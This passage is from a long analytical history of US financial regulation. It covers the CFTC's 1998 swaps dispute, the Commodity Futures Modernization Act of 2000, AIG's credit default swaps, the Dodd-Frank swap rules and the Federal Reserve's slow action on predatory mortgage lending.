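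Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, answered at the same hearing that the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction over futures and commodity options applied both on and off exchanges. The 1992 law let the CFTC grant exemptions "either unconditionally or on stated terms or conditions", and the members of Congress who settled the final text had written that the agency could revise exemptions to "respond to future developments". Born said the Treasury's bill would stop the CFTC from acting in an emergency and would hand its work to a Working Group with no budget or staff. She also pointed to losses that were already appearing, citing a press report that J.P. Morgan had $659 million in non-performing assets, 90% of them from Asian derivatives customers who had defaulted.

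Born's argument seems to fit the wording of the statute better than Levitt's. A power to set conditions is some power to regulate, and Congress had not limited how demanding the conditions could be. But her argument applied only to swaps that were futures or commodity options, and the CFTC had avoided saying which swaps were.

By then Born had already agreed to wait. On 24 July she wrote to Bob Smith, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, that the CFTC would not propose or issue new rules on swaps or hybrids until Congress reconvened the next year. Eight trade associations called the letter constructive. Summers and Levitt wanted more, but they disagreed about what the letter said. Summers told the Senate committee that Born had repeated the CFTC's 1989 position that swaps are "not appropriately regulated as futures". Levitt complained at the same hearing that she had not said this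 and should have.

### Could a question make a swap void?

The dispute stemmed from an old worry that a court might rule that a swap was an illegal future and void it. The CFTC's opponents said that by asking how to regulate swaps, the agency implied that they were futures, and that a company that had lost money on one might then refuse to pay. This argument is stronger for some kinds of swap than for others.

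| Kind of swap | If a court called it a future | Effect of the concept release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within the terms of the 1993 exemption | Legal, because exempt | None on existing contracts; possible new duties for later ones |
| Based on a company's shares or certain other securities | Illegal, and the CFTC could not exempt it | None in law, but it drew attention to the danger |
| Too standardised for the 1993 exemption | Probably illegal, unless the CFTC widened the exemption | None in law; the CFTC asked whether to widen it |

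Firm A's interest-rate swap belongs in the first row. Even if a judge had ruled that it was a future, the 1993 exemption would have protected it, and the CFTC had just confirmed that the exemption was still in force. Summers did not really dispute this. He said the uncertainty about swaps that the CFTC could clearly exempt came from "the possibility of increased regulation". That possibility might make a bank hesitate to enter a new swap, but it did not give anyone a way out of an existing one.

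The argument is much better for swaps based on securities. Summers mentioned derivatives on shares, emerging-market securities and credit. Because of the Shad–Johnson Accord, the CFTC could not have exempted these swaps if a court had ruled that they were futures, so the dealers' fear was reasonable. But the problem came from the statutes, and a party that lost money on a swap could have raised it in court in any of the previous years. The release might have encouraged somebody to try, but it could not have decided the case. A court would still have had to apply the statute, and the CFTC had expressly said that it was not changing the status of any contract.

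The standardised swaps got less attention. Born told the senators that any swap outside the exemption might already violate the Commodity Exchange Act if it was a future, and might also be illegal under state gambling laws. These contracts would remain at legal risk if the CFTC said nothing, and the agency needed to ask questions if it was going to make them legal.

Summers argued more subtly that everyone had agreed for ten years to let the market grow without settling whether the law covered it, and that the CFTC had upset this "fragile consensus". That fairly describes the period, but the 1993 exemption, which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had supported, was already based on the premise that some swaps might be futures. Rosen objected in her email that "we could never discuss possible regulation of any market" if merely discussing it did so much harm. Summers replied in his testimony,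 in effect, that the CFTC had published many other reviews of its rules without alarming anyone.

Both sides had poor evidence about actual harm. Summers cited reports that dealers were pulling back from agricultural customers, that companies were delaying derivatives on their own shares, and that a software firm had chosen to set up in Britain. He gave no names or figures. Born said in 2009 that the CFTC's economists had looked for signs of business moving abroad and found none.

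The second part of the June bill would have dealt with the most serious legal danger, and Congress could have passed it without suspending the CFTC's powers. Born opposed it too, because it would "retroactively legalize" contracts that had been illegal since 1982. This was her weakest position because, although she was right that the release made no swap void, she resisted a remedy for the swaps most at risk.

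In 2013 the economist Brad DeLong, who had written papers with Summers, made a broader claim than Summers had in 1998. He posted on Twitter that Born's approach "made all existing derivatives contracts unenforceable". Kwak, a critic of Summers, replied that the CFTC could have exempted existing contracts from any new rule. He conceded that the assurance he quoted covered only the release itself, not any later rules. That concession was unnecessary, because elsewhere in the release the CFTC had promised that new restrictions would apply "prospectively only".

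### Long-Term Capital Management

On 23 September 1998 the Treasury told the CFTC that Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund for very wealthy investors, was in trouble. Born described the fund's position to the House Banking Committee on 1 October, taking most of her figures from press reports (CFTC 1998). The fund's capital had fallen below $1 billion, but it had borrowed to hold as much as $125 billion of securities. It also had derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.25 trillion, mostly swaps. To prevent a default, its largest creditors agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

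A fund with $1 billion of capital and $125 billion of securities loses all its capital if the securities fall by 0.8%. Born also said that the notional amount of the derivatives was as much as 1,300 times the fund's capital, and two weeks later put it at about 1,000 times. These ratios are less alarming than they sound, partly because they use notional amounts and partly because the fund had just lost most of its capital. Greenberger recalled that it had begun the year with $4.4 billion, and $125 billion of securities would be about 28 times that.

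The CFTC received daily reports of LTCM's positions on American futures exchanges and knew the fund was meeting its obligations there, but no federal agency received reports on its swaps. The banks that traded those swaps with LTCM reportedly didn't know how much the fund had borrowed elsewhere, and LTCM generally refused to give them collateral at the start of a trade. Two months earlier, Summers had told the Senate that such institutions could protect themselves against the failure of a trading partner.

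In a speech on 15 October, *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management L.P.*, Born (1998) said that she had had no fixed view in May on whether the rules should change, but that the episode had convinced her that "more transparency is clearly necessary". She thought that reporting requirements might have averted some of LTCM's difficulties. That is plausible, but the CFTC could not have introduced them in time. It had twice extended the deadline for comments on the concept release, most recently to 13 October, and had not proposed a rule. Its questions also did not cover the money that LTCM had borrowed to buy securities. The episode was good evidence that nobody was watching a dangerous part of the market, but much weaker evidence that the CFTC would have stopped this fund.

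### The moratorium

Within days of the rescue, a House-Senate conference committee attached the "Financial Markets Reassurance Act of 1998" to the agriculture spending bill. Born told the Banking Committee that the provision barred the CFTC from proposing or adopting any new regulation on over-the-counter swaps until 30 March 1999, except in limited circumstances. She warned that Congress was restraining the only federal agency with statutory authority over funds like LTCM. The moratorium became law that month in an appropriations act. Congress explained in an accompanying report that it wanted to give the Working Group more time to study derivatives and hedge funds.

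Later accounts overstate the moratorium. The Project On Government Oversight describes it as a ban on "any action" by the CFTC, but the terms Born gave concerned new rules. Stanford Magazine says it lasted for the rest of her term, but it expired in March 1999 and she left that June. In July 1998 she had already promised to propose nothing until Congress returned in the new year, so the law extended the delay by about three months. It also removed her option of withdrawing that promise after the LTCM crisis.

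The rider passed, unlike the June bill, even though the turmoil around LTCM had just given Congress a reason to hesitate. According to Greenberger, Republicans on the Banking Committee were furious on 1 October that a private fund could have endangered the banks, and he remembered the committee's chairman, Jim Leach, saying that Born had reason to feel vindicated. But by then the moratorium was part of a spending bill that had to pass. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees also wrote to Rubin asking for a Working Group study of derivatives. One of them later told a U.S. Senate hearing that they had asked for it because of the turmoil around LTCM and the possibility that the CFTC would "unilaterally regulate" the market.

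### What the participants said afterwards

After the 2008 financial crisis, Born's four main opponents each made a different concession. Levitt came closest to accepting her case. He told Stanford Magazine that regulators "should have considered the implications" of the fast-growing derivatives market and, according to Kwak, wished he had negotiated with Born over existing contracts. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that the crisis had exposed a "flaw" in his belief in markets. He rejected Born's claim that he had told her over lunch in 1996 that there was no need for a law against fraud, but she stood by it. Summers told the official inquiry into the crisis that derivatives regulation was "manifestly inadequate" by 2008, but that people could not necessarily have foreseen the risks years before.

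Rubin said that he had never opposed regulating derivatives and that the financial industry's resistance had been "insurmountable". He complained that Born had been "strident". Some older evidence supports his claim about his own views. In the notes of April 1998 he accepts the substance of what Born was doing. In his 2003 memoir, written before the crisis, he recalled Summers mockingly comparing his worries about derivatives to a preference for wooden tennis racquets. Even Greenberger, who blamed him for refusing to deal with Born, remembered him pressing Greenspan to accept some regulation after LTCM. But in the spring of 1998 Rubin himself had brought the industry's objections to the Working Group, and had threatened to deny the CFTC's jurisdiction if Born asked the public for comment.

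## 1999–2010: the power is abolished, the crisis comes, and the power returns

The moratorium ran out in March 1999, and the CFTC did not use the power it had regained. Brooksley Born left in June. Her successor, William Rainer, joined the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC in asking Congress to remove most of that power permanently. Congress did so in December 2000, then restored and enlarged the power in July 2010, after a crisis in which the government had to rescue American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold swaps on mortgage securities.

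### What the Working Group recommended

On 9 November 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets sent Congress its report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). Rainer signed it with Alan Greenspan, Arthur Levitt and Lawrence Summers, who was now Treasury secretary. Their main recommendations were unanimous:

- Congress should exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act, except swaps on physical commodities in limited supply, such as grain or metals.
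- Electronic systems on which such parties traded swaps for themselves should also be outside the Act.
- Clearing houses for swaps should be legal, provided that a federal agency or a suitable foreign regulator supervised them.
- Nobody should be able to escape a losing swap merely because it had failed to meet the terms of an exemption.
- State gambling laws should not apply to the excluded swaps.

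The four officials found "no compelling evidence of problems involving bilateral swap agreements" that would justify regulation under the Commodity Exchange Act. They repeated Summers's 1998 arguments that large institutions could look after themselves and that interest rates were hard to manipulate. They added that most dealers belonged to banks or brokerage groups, which some federal agency oversaw at least indirectly.

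The Working Group knew that a few dealers were exceptions, belonging to insurance, finance or energy companies that no banking or securities regulator supervised. It recommended no legislation for them because their market share was small and their trading partners seemed to be keeping the dealers' risks in check. That was a fair description of the market in 1998, when the world's 25 largest dealers were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. But an energy company, Enron, and an insurer, AIG, later did the most to discredit the 2000 law.

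The officials accepted that swaps might someday need regulating. They expected to keep watching the market, and thought the CFTC might be a suitable regulator if electronic trading systems began to set prices for other markets. Shortly before the report was published, Williams (1999) noted in a White House Council of Economic Advisers memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, that the draft left open who would regulate the market if the need arose.

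At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry's *President's Working Group Report of OTC Derivatives* (2000), Senator Tom Harkin objected that the exclusion the officials wanted would be harder to change than the existing exemption. The CFTC could change an exemption quickly if something went wrong. "With an exclusion, you have to have an act of Congress," he said. Summers agreed that an exemption was more flexible, but said that as long as traders thought the CFTC might use that flexibility, they would lack legal certainty and might book their trades abroad.

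The fourth recommendation would have been enough to protect existing swaps in court, but only an exclusion could also assure dealers that the CFTC would not impose new duties on them.

### A bill inside a spending bill

The law that created the CFTC requires Congress to renew the agency's authorisation periodically. The authorisation was due to expire on 30 September 2000, and Congress took up the Working Group's plan as part of the renewal bill (Jickling, 2003, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee, warned in February that Congress might have only three months to pass the bill because it was an election year.

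Three House committees then each wrote a version of the bill. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (Jickling, 2003) reports that the Agriculture Committee's version put futures on single stocks under the CFTC, while the Commerce Committee's put them mainly under the SEC. The Banking Committee's version would have let banks sell swaps to customers with as little as $5 million in assets. The House passed a combined bill on 19 October by 377 votes to 4, but the Senate never voted on its own version.

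Phil Gramm, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, caused part of the delay. He insisted that the bill also bar the SEC from regulating swaps, according to an American Banker report of September 2000 quoted in the encyclopedia article *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The Working Group had not asked for this. After negotiations between the committees, the agencies and the White House, members introduced a final text of more than 240 pages on 14 December, in the lame-duck session. Congress passed it the next day as part of an omnibus spending bill, and President Clinton signed it on 21 December. The law made permanent the loss of power that a 1998 spending bill had temporarily imposed on the CFTC.

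Critics are only partly right that Congress passed the Act without noticing what was in it. The exclusion from CFTC oversight had gone through public hearings, and the October vote was nearly unanimous. But few members can have read the final text in a day, and the limits on the SEC got much less scrutiny than the rest.

### What the Act put out of reach

The final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, sorted contracts by what they were based on. The table shows how it treated private contracts between "eligible contract participants", which included financial institutions, companies with more than $10 million in assets and wealthy individuals.

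| Contract based on | What the CFTC could still do | What the SEC could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates, currencies or other financial measures | Supervise a clearing house, if the parties used one | Nothing |
| Shares, bonds or other securities | The same | Punish fraud, manipulation and insider trading, but not require registration or reports |
| Energy or metals | Punish manipulation and some fraud, unless the parties had negotiated the terms individually | Nothing |
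| Farm products | Use all its existing powers | Nothing |

The restrictions on the SEC were unusually strict. It could not require, recommend or even suggest that a swap based on securities be registered, and it could not demand reports or records as "prophylactic measures" against fraud. It could still take fraudsters to court, but without the information that would have helped it find them. The definition of a swap included credit default swaps by name.

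The Act also settled the question of void contracts by barring courts from cancelling a swap between eligible parties just because it failed to fit an exemption or exclusion. *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation* (2001), a legal analysis for the swaps industry, said its readers' concerns about this had been "fully put to rest".

State gambling laws were the remaining threat to swaps. Many states had banned bucket shops, businesses that took bets on prices without buying or selling anything, and a swap can look like such a bet. A 1992 amendment had already protected the transactions that the CFTC exempted, as notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile show. In 2000 Congress extended this protection to swaps that no agency had examined. The U.S. Code (2003) similarly overrides these gambling laws for banks' swaps, but leaves general state laws against fraud in force.

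Congress departed most clearly from the Working Group's advice on energy. The officials had wanted commodities in finite supply to stay under the Commodity Exchange Act, with the CFTC free to grant exemptions, but Congress wrote an exemption for energy and metals into the statute. Critics later called it the "Enron loophole" because Enron, which ran a large online energy market, was a main beneficiary. But *Regulation of Energy Derivatives* (Jickling 2008) points out that private energy contracts had never been regulated, and that the CFTC had exempted many of them in 1993. The real effect of the statutory exemption was to stop the CFTC from reversing its own exemptions.

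The CFTC kept enough power to bring some cases. It charged Enron with manipulating natural gas prices, and Enron agreed in 2004 to pay $35 million. But the CFTC was less able to prevent trouble. Senate investigators found that Amaranth, a hedge fund that collapsed in 2006 after huge bets on natural gas, had avoided limits on its positions by moving its trading from a regulated exchange to an exempt electronic market. In May 2008, more than seven years after this gap opened, Congress overrode a presidential veto of a farm bill that put such markets under CFTC rules if they played a significant part in setting prices. Private contracts between two parties remained largely exempt.

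### How large the market became

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, surveys the world's private derivatives twice a year. It reports their notional amount and their gross market value, which is the cost of replacing every contract at current prices.

| Date | Notional amount | Gross market value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 1998 | $80 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
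| June 2008 | $684 trillion | $20.4 trillion |
| End of 2008 | $592 trillion | $33.9 trillion |

These are the figures as the BIS first published them. In the second half of 2008 the notional amount fell, but the market value rose by two-thirds because prices had moved so far that existing contracts were worth much more to one side or the other. Anyone watching only the notional amount would have thought the danger was shrinking.

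Notional amounts also mislead in the other direction. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy and Pushed the Financial System* (Lincoln, 2012), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, compares the 2008 total with the value of all the world's assets, $178 trillion. The comparison means little, since notional amounts are not money at risk. About two-thirds of the total was in interest-rate contracts like Firm A's. The worrying growth was in credit default swaps, which rose from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion three years later.

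It is hard to tell how much of this growth the Act caused. The whole market grew about 30% a year between 2000 and 2008 by Lincoln's figures, but by another count it had grown more than 40% a year in the mid-1990s, when the law was still uncertain. The BIS figures are also worldwide, and much of the trading took place in London, outside the reach of American law.

### How AIG's swaps failed

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to cover the loss if the borrower defaults. Unlike an insurance customer, the buyer does not have to own the debt. AIG sold these swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which had offices in Connecticut and London.

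The dangerous ones covered collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pooled bonds, many of them backed by risky mortgages, and sold claims on the pool in layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first, so the top layer seemed very safe.

Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of a top layer and pays AIG 0.1% a year, or $1 million, for protection. AIG expects never to pay out: according to Lincoln, its models put the chance of ever making a payment at 0.15%. But the contract also requires AIG to hand over collateral if the market price of the layer falls far enough, and more if AIG's own credit rating falls. If the price drops to 70 cents on the dollar, AIG may have to hand over up to $300 million in cash, equal to 300 years of fees, even if every mortgage payment has arrived on time.

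AIG's actual contracts followed this pattern. The company had largely stopped selling protection on mortgage CDOs by early 2006, but it was still bound by the swaps it had already sold. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in collateral. AIG disputed Goldman's prices and at first handed over $450 million. Other banks made similar demands, and by mid-2008 AIG had posted more than $13 billion. On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrade entitled its customers to billions more in collateral, which AIG did not have.

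The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake for the government. In November it set up a company to buy the CDOs from the banks. The banks received about $27 billion and kept $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already posted, so they recovered the full face value of $62 billion. Total government commitments eventually reached $182 billion. The Treasury later reported that the government had recovered all the money plus a profit of almost $23 billion, but that outcome was uncertain in 2008.

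AIG did not have to post collateral on its credit default swaps at the start, but it did later, and those demands ruined it. Lincoln is therefore wrong to write that AIG took on $500 billion of risk through the swaps without having to post any collateral. The $500 billion figure also overstates the risk, because most of it consisted of swaps that European banks had bought to reduce the capital their own regulators required, and AIG lost little on those. The swaps on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts came to about $78 billion.

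AIG also had problems besides its swaps. Its life insurance companies had lent out securities and invested the cash they received in mortgage bonds. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, the bonds had lost much of their value. Between September and December 2008 AIG paid about $44 billion to these borrowers, roughly twice what it paid in new collateral on its swaps over the same period.

### Who supervised AIG

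State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies, including their lending of securities. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised the parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank, and the OTS's authority extended to Financial Products.

The OTS did not use that authority well. Its acting director, Scott Polakoff, told the Senate in March 2009 that in hindsight it should have ordered AIG to stop selling credit default swaps before December 2005. A lack of legal power therefore does not fully explain the disaster. The OTS specialised in savings banks and did not understand the risk. It was also supervising AIG as a company, and no agency was collecting data on the whole market for credit default swaps, so nobody could easily see how many banks depended on the same seller.

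The 2000 Act overrode state gambling laws but not state insurance laws, so states might still have regulated credit default swaps as insurance. Lincoln argues that if they had, AIG would have had to hold reserves against its swaps. In September 2008 New York's insurance department announced that it would regulate some credit default swaps as insurance, but two months later it shelved the plan because federal agencies were preparing to act.

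### The Inquiry Commission and its dissenters

In 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Democrats chose six of its members, including Born, and Republicans chose four. Only the six Democratic appointees endorsed the main report of January 2011, which called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

The majority gave three reasons. Credit default swaps had reassured investors in mortgage securities, which kept money flowing into bad loans. Swaps had also let banks build "synthetic" CDOs, which contained bets on mortgage bonds instead of the bonds themselves, so one bad mortgage could cause losses many times over. When prices fell, firms did not know who owed what to whom and stopped trusting one another.

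Three of the Republican appointees, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, wrote a joint dissent. They thought the majority had put too much weight on American deregulation, since several European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and failing banks. They argued that a worldwide credit bubble came first, and that large firms then made themselves vulnerable by concentrating their holdings in housing and borrowing too much. They accepted that the failure of AIG, one such firm, could have spread to the firms it owed, but treated this as one of ten causes.

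Peter Wallison, the fourth, blamed the government's housing policy, which he said had pushed lenders into making risky loans. He found no good evidence that credit default swaps had spread the crisis from firm to firm, and regarded AIG as an exception. The swaps on Lehman's own debt supported this finding. After Lehman failed, their sellers had to pay buyers only about $5 billion once offsetting contracts had cancelled out, and the payments went smoothly.

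The dissenters have the stronger argument about the crisis as a whole. A law on American swaps cannot have been the main cause of a housing bubble that also appeared in Spain and Ireland. But their points do not refute the case about AIG. AIG had sold a large amount of protection with little capital behind it, no agency had required more, and the government felt unable to let it fail. Wallison's example also depended partly on other sellers being able to pay, and the rescue of AIG the day after Lehman's bankruptcy helped ensure that they could.

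### Would the 1998 inquiry have prevented it?

In The Fiscal Times' *Controversy Dogs Efforts to Regulate Derivatives*, Michael Greenberger, who had helped write the concept release, said that regulation "would've prevented the meltdown" because the information it produced would have undermined the theory that house prices always rise. His claim seems too strong, because data on swaps would have shown who was exposed to a fall in house prices, but not that a fall was coming. Investors already had plenty of data on mortgages and still misjudged them.

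A narrower and more convincing claim is that AIG would have sold fewer swaps if it had needed to set aside capital or post collateral when it sold each one. Even Scott Talbott, a lobbyist for large financial firms, told The Fiscal Times that such requirements would have helped reduce the risk of AIG's positions. But the 1998 inquiry would have led to that result only if many other things had also gone right.

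The CFTC may not have had the authority to regulate credit default swaps. If a credit default swap on a single security was a future, the Shad–Johnson Accord made it illegal. If it was not, the CFTC might have had no power over it at all. Either way, workable rules probably required a new statute. When Congress passed one in 2010, it gave the SEC, rather than the CFTC, authority over most swaps of the kind that ruined AIG.

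The CFTC would also have needed more staff. It had fewer than 600 employees in the late 1990s and about 450 by 2008, and most oversaw futures exchanges. It could perhaps have run a reporting system, but checking the risk models of the largest banks would have been much harder. And AIG might have moved more of its swap business to London.

Politics was also an obstacle. Dan Waldman, the CFTC's general counsel in the late 1990s, doubted that the agency could have imposed even simple reporting rules, because sceptics of the market "couldn't even whisper" their doubts. Clinton later said he had been wrong to accept his advisers' view of derivatives, but he doubted that the Republican Congress would have approved regulation.

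So the inquiry by itself would probably not have saved AIG, and would almost certainly not have stopped the housing crash. The 2000 Act looks worse than the moratorium by this test. AIG sold most of its dangerous swaps several years after the concept release, when the market looked very different from the one the Working Group had described. Harkin argued that an agency with a revisable exemption could respond to such a change. The regulators of 2004 might have done nothing, as the OTS did, but the Act had barred the SEC from asking for routine reports even if it had wanted them.

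### Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. Title VII of the act repealed the main exclusions of 2000. The act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could put a company like AIG under Federal Reserve supervision.

In the earlier example, Bank B's failure left Firm A with a cost of about $6.6 million to replace its interest-rate swap. Under Title VII, if A is also a bank, the two must usually send a standard swap like this to a clearing house, which becomes the counterparty to each. Both post initial margin, a deposit against future losses. As rates rise, B must also pay variation margin, which covers the loss so far. By the time B fails, these payments have covered most or all of the $6.6 million, and the initial margin protects the clearing house while it replaces the trade.

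The Working Group had hoped in 1999 that dealers would clear swaps voluntarily. Jickling reported that two years after Congress made this legal, dealers still ran the market much as before. Title VII therefore required clearing for the types of swap that regulators designate. Ordinary companies that use swaps to reduce business risks can opt out.

Some swaps are too unusual for a clearing house to handle, as AIG's probably were. For these, Title VII requires dealers to hold capital and collect margin, at rates set by bank regulators for banks and by the CFTC or SEC for other dealers. Parties must report every swap, cleared or not, to a central data store, much as the GAO had recommended in 1994. Dealers must register, and standard swaps that have to be cleared must generally also trade on an exchange or similar platform.

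Congress kept two regulators and divided swaps between them. The CFTC got swaps on interest rates, currencies, commodities and broad indexes, while the SEC got those on a single security or loan, or on a narrow index. The 2000 Act's definition of a narrow index includes any index of nine or fewer securities. The SEC therefore regulates a credit default swap on one company, while the CFTC regulates one on an index of 125 companies. Title VII also barred states from regulating swaps as insurance, which New York had considered doing.

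The industry fought parts of the bill. Warren Buffett lobbied against requiring collateral on existing swaps, which reportedly would have cost his company up to $8 billion. Dan Crowley, a lawyer for the financial industry, told The Fiscal Times that the 2000 exemption had been a mistake but that the new bill was an overreaction. He doubted it would help regulators get ahead of the next new product. One section, which made banks move some of their swap business into separate companies, survived in weakened form until December 2014, when Congress repealed most of it through a spending bill.

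There was still concern that business would move abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation in the 111th Congress* (2011) discussed how American rules could match those of other countries and avoid a "race to the bottom". But the threat was weaker than in 1998, because G20 leaders had agreed in September 2009 that standardised derivatives should go through clearing houses.

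### The missed deadlines

Title VII gave the CFTC and SEC 360 days, until 16 July 2011, to write most of their rules. They missed that deadline for nearly all the main ones.

| Rule | Adopted | Late by about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFTC: reporting of swaps | December 2011 | 5 months |
| Both: definition of a swap | July 2012 | 1 year |
| CFTC: trading platforms | May 2013 | 1 year 10 months |
| CFTC: margin for uncleared swaps | December 2015 | 4 years 5 months |
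| SEC: capital and margin for dealers | June 2019 | 7 years 11 months |
| SEC: trading platforms | November 2023 | 12 years 3 months |

Even then, the rules took years to come into force. Dealers began compulsory clearing of some interest-rate and credit swaps in March 2013. The SEC's reporting requirement for security-based swaps took effect in November 2021, thirteen years after AIG's rescue.

Some delay was unavoidable because the two agencies had to write dozens of rules at once, and many of those rules depended on a definition of a swap that both had to approve. Congress also gave the CFTC only about $205 million of the $308 million it requested for the 2012 budget year, although the market it was taking on was several times the size of the one it already oversaw.

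Opponents also used the courts. Title VII required the CFTC to limit the size of speculative positions in energy and metals by January 2011. The agency adopted limits nine months late, and two trade associations sued. In September 2012 a federal judge threw out the rule because the CFTC had assumed that the statute required limits and had not first settled whether it had to find them necessary. The CFTC adopted a replacement in October 2020, almost ten years after the original deadline.

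## 1994–2010: three other warnings in American finance

While Congress was removing the CFTC's power over swaps, other American regulators were having trouble with mortgages and hedge funds. The Federal Reserve gained the power to ban abusive mortgage lending in 1994 but did not issue a broad rule until July 2008. The agency that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt, had a clear duty to keep them solvent but too little power to do it. The SEC issued a rule for hedge fund managers, claiming authority under a 1940 law, but a court struck the rule down.

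### The Federal Reserve's power over mortgages

Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) in 1994, after evidence emerged that lenders were selling expensive loans to poor homeowners. Most of the Act applied only to refinancing and home equity loans with an interest rate more than 10 percentage points above that of comparable Treasury securities, or fees above about 8% of the loan. But Congress also wrote that the Federal Reserve Board "shall prohibit" mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. The Senate committee expected new abuses and wanted the Board to deal with them, according to *Role of Federal Reserve in Bank Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

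The Federal Reserve Board could write rules for every mortgage lender, but it could not send examiners to most of them. No federal agency routinely examined independent mortgage companies. Large banking groups also lent through subsidiaries that were not banks, such as Citigroup's CitiFinancial. The Federal Reserve oversaw the parent companies, but in January 1998 it adopted a formal policy of neither routinely checking these subsidiaries for compliance with consumer law nor investigating complaints about them.

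Edward Gramlich, an economist who joined the Board in 1997, chaired its committee on consumer affairs. He never wanted to stop subprime lending (lending to people with weak credit records). In his April 2000 speech *Predatory Lending* (Gramlich, 2000), he welcomed the fact that home-purchase loans to low-income borrowers had grown by nearly 75% in five years. But he was worried about the abuses that came with the growth. The OTS, the savings-bank regulator, had also been warning about the risks of subprime loans since June 1998, as ProPublica's *The Regulators Who Saw Crisis Coming* recounts.

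After public hearings in 2000, Federal Reserve staff proposed barring all lenders from making mortgages based only on the value of the house, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. Senior officials rejected the proposal, according to *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. In December 2001 the Board adopted a much narrower rule, which lowered the interest-rate threshold for HOEPA's protections from 10 points above the Treasury rate to 8 and counted the cost of credit insurance as a fee. Its economists expected the share of subprime first mortgages covered by HOEPA to rise from 9% to as much as 38%. The actual share was about 1%, probably in part because lenders changed their terms. For example, a lender that had been charging 9 points above the Treasury rate could avoid HOEPA's coverage by charging 7.9.

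The rule did some good. In *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), Gramlich recalled that virtually all banks soon stopped selling single-premium credit insurance, which he called the "predatory lending instrument of choice at the time". Lenders typically added the whole premium to the loan at the start, so borrowers paid interest on it for years.

Gramlich also privately urged Alan Greenspan to have examiners look at the nonbank subsidiaries. "He was opposed to it, so I did not really pursue it," he told the Wall Street Journal in 2007. Officials gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission several reasons for holding back:

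- Scott Alvarez, the Federal Reserve's general counsel, said that a broad rule might stop legitimate loans, while lenders could easily get around a detailed one.
- Sandra Braunstein, who later ran the consumer division, said that Greenspan and others did not want to burden the subsidiaries when their independent competitors faced no examinations.
- Greenspan said that the Federal Reserve lacked the staff, and that a partial examination would work as a seal of approval.
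- He also thought that fraud was a matter for law enforcement.

The 2001 rule supports Alvarez's point about detailed rules. The argument about staff is weaker, because the Federal Reserve funds itself from interest on its bonds and did not have to ask Congress for money. The appeal to law enforcement is weaker still. Between 2000 and Greenspan's departure in 2006, the Federal Reserve referred only three lenders to the Justice Department for discrimination in mortgage lending.

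Gramlich himself defended the Federal Reserve in the 2007 interview. He said that independent lenders, which were "basically beyond its legal authority", made more than half of the loans, and that senators who blamed the Federal Reserve were "just off base". He was right that it lacked the authority to examine those lenders, but HOEPA rules applied to them too. A rule without examiners would have been less effective, but borrowers could have sued under it. Sheila Bair, who had dissented from the CFTC's energy exemption in 1993 and later chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thought that a rule requiring proof of income from every borrower was the "one bullet" that might have prevented the crisis.

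The Board finally approved a broad rule on 14 July 2008 (Federal Reserve Board, *Board issues final rule amending home mortgage provisions of Regulation Z*, 2008). It covered virtually all subprime mortgages and required lenders to verify income and consider whether the borrower could repay, much as the staff had proposed eight years earlier. By then the subprime market had been shut for about a year. The Board was able to act without a new law once it changed its view of the existing one.

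The three Republicans who dissented jointly from the inquiry's report accepted part of this criticism. In their *Dissenting Statement* (Hennessey 2011), they agreed that risky lending by nonbank lenders had done "tremendous damage in an ineffectively regulated environment".

### State laws and federal preemption

States acted before the Federal Reserve did. In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending with a lower fee threshold than HOEPA's, and other states copied it. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) describes states and cities filling a void that Congress had left, and lenders responding with a "full-scale attack".

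Georgia's Fair Lending Act of 2002 was one of the strictest state lending laws. It let borrowers sue the investors who had bought their loans as well as the original lender, in some cases with no clear limit on damages. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's said it would stop rating securities that contained loans covered by the Act. Lenders could not easily sell mortgages without a rating, so the legislature weakened the Act in March. The episode supported the lenders' claim that a badly drafted state law could cut off credit, but also showed that a state could correct its mistake within months.

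Lenders also asked federal regulators for preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. The OTS quickly exempted savings banks from Georgia's Act. In February 2003 National City, a national bank, asked its regulator, the OCC, for the same treatment (Inside Mortgage Finance, *National City Asks OCC to Preempt Controversial Georgia Fair Lending Law*, 2003). Banks could choose their type of charter, so an exemption from one regulator put pressure on the others to match it. On 31 July the OCC (2003) ruled that the Act did not apply to national banks and proposed a general rule on preemption.

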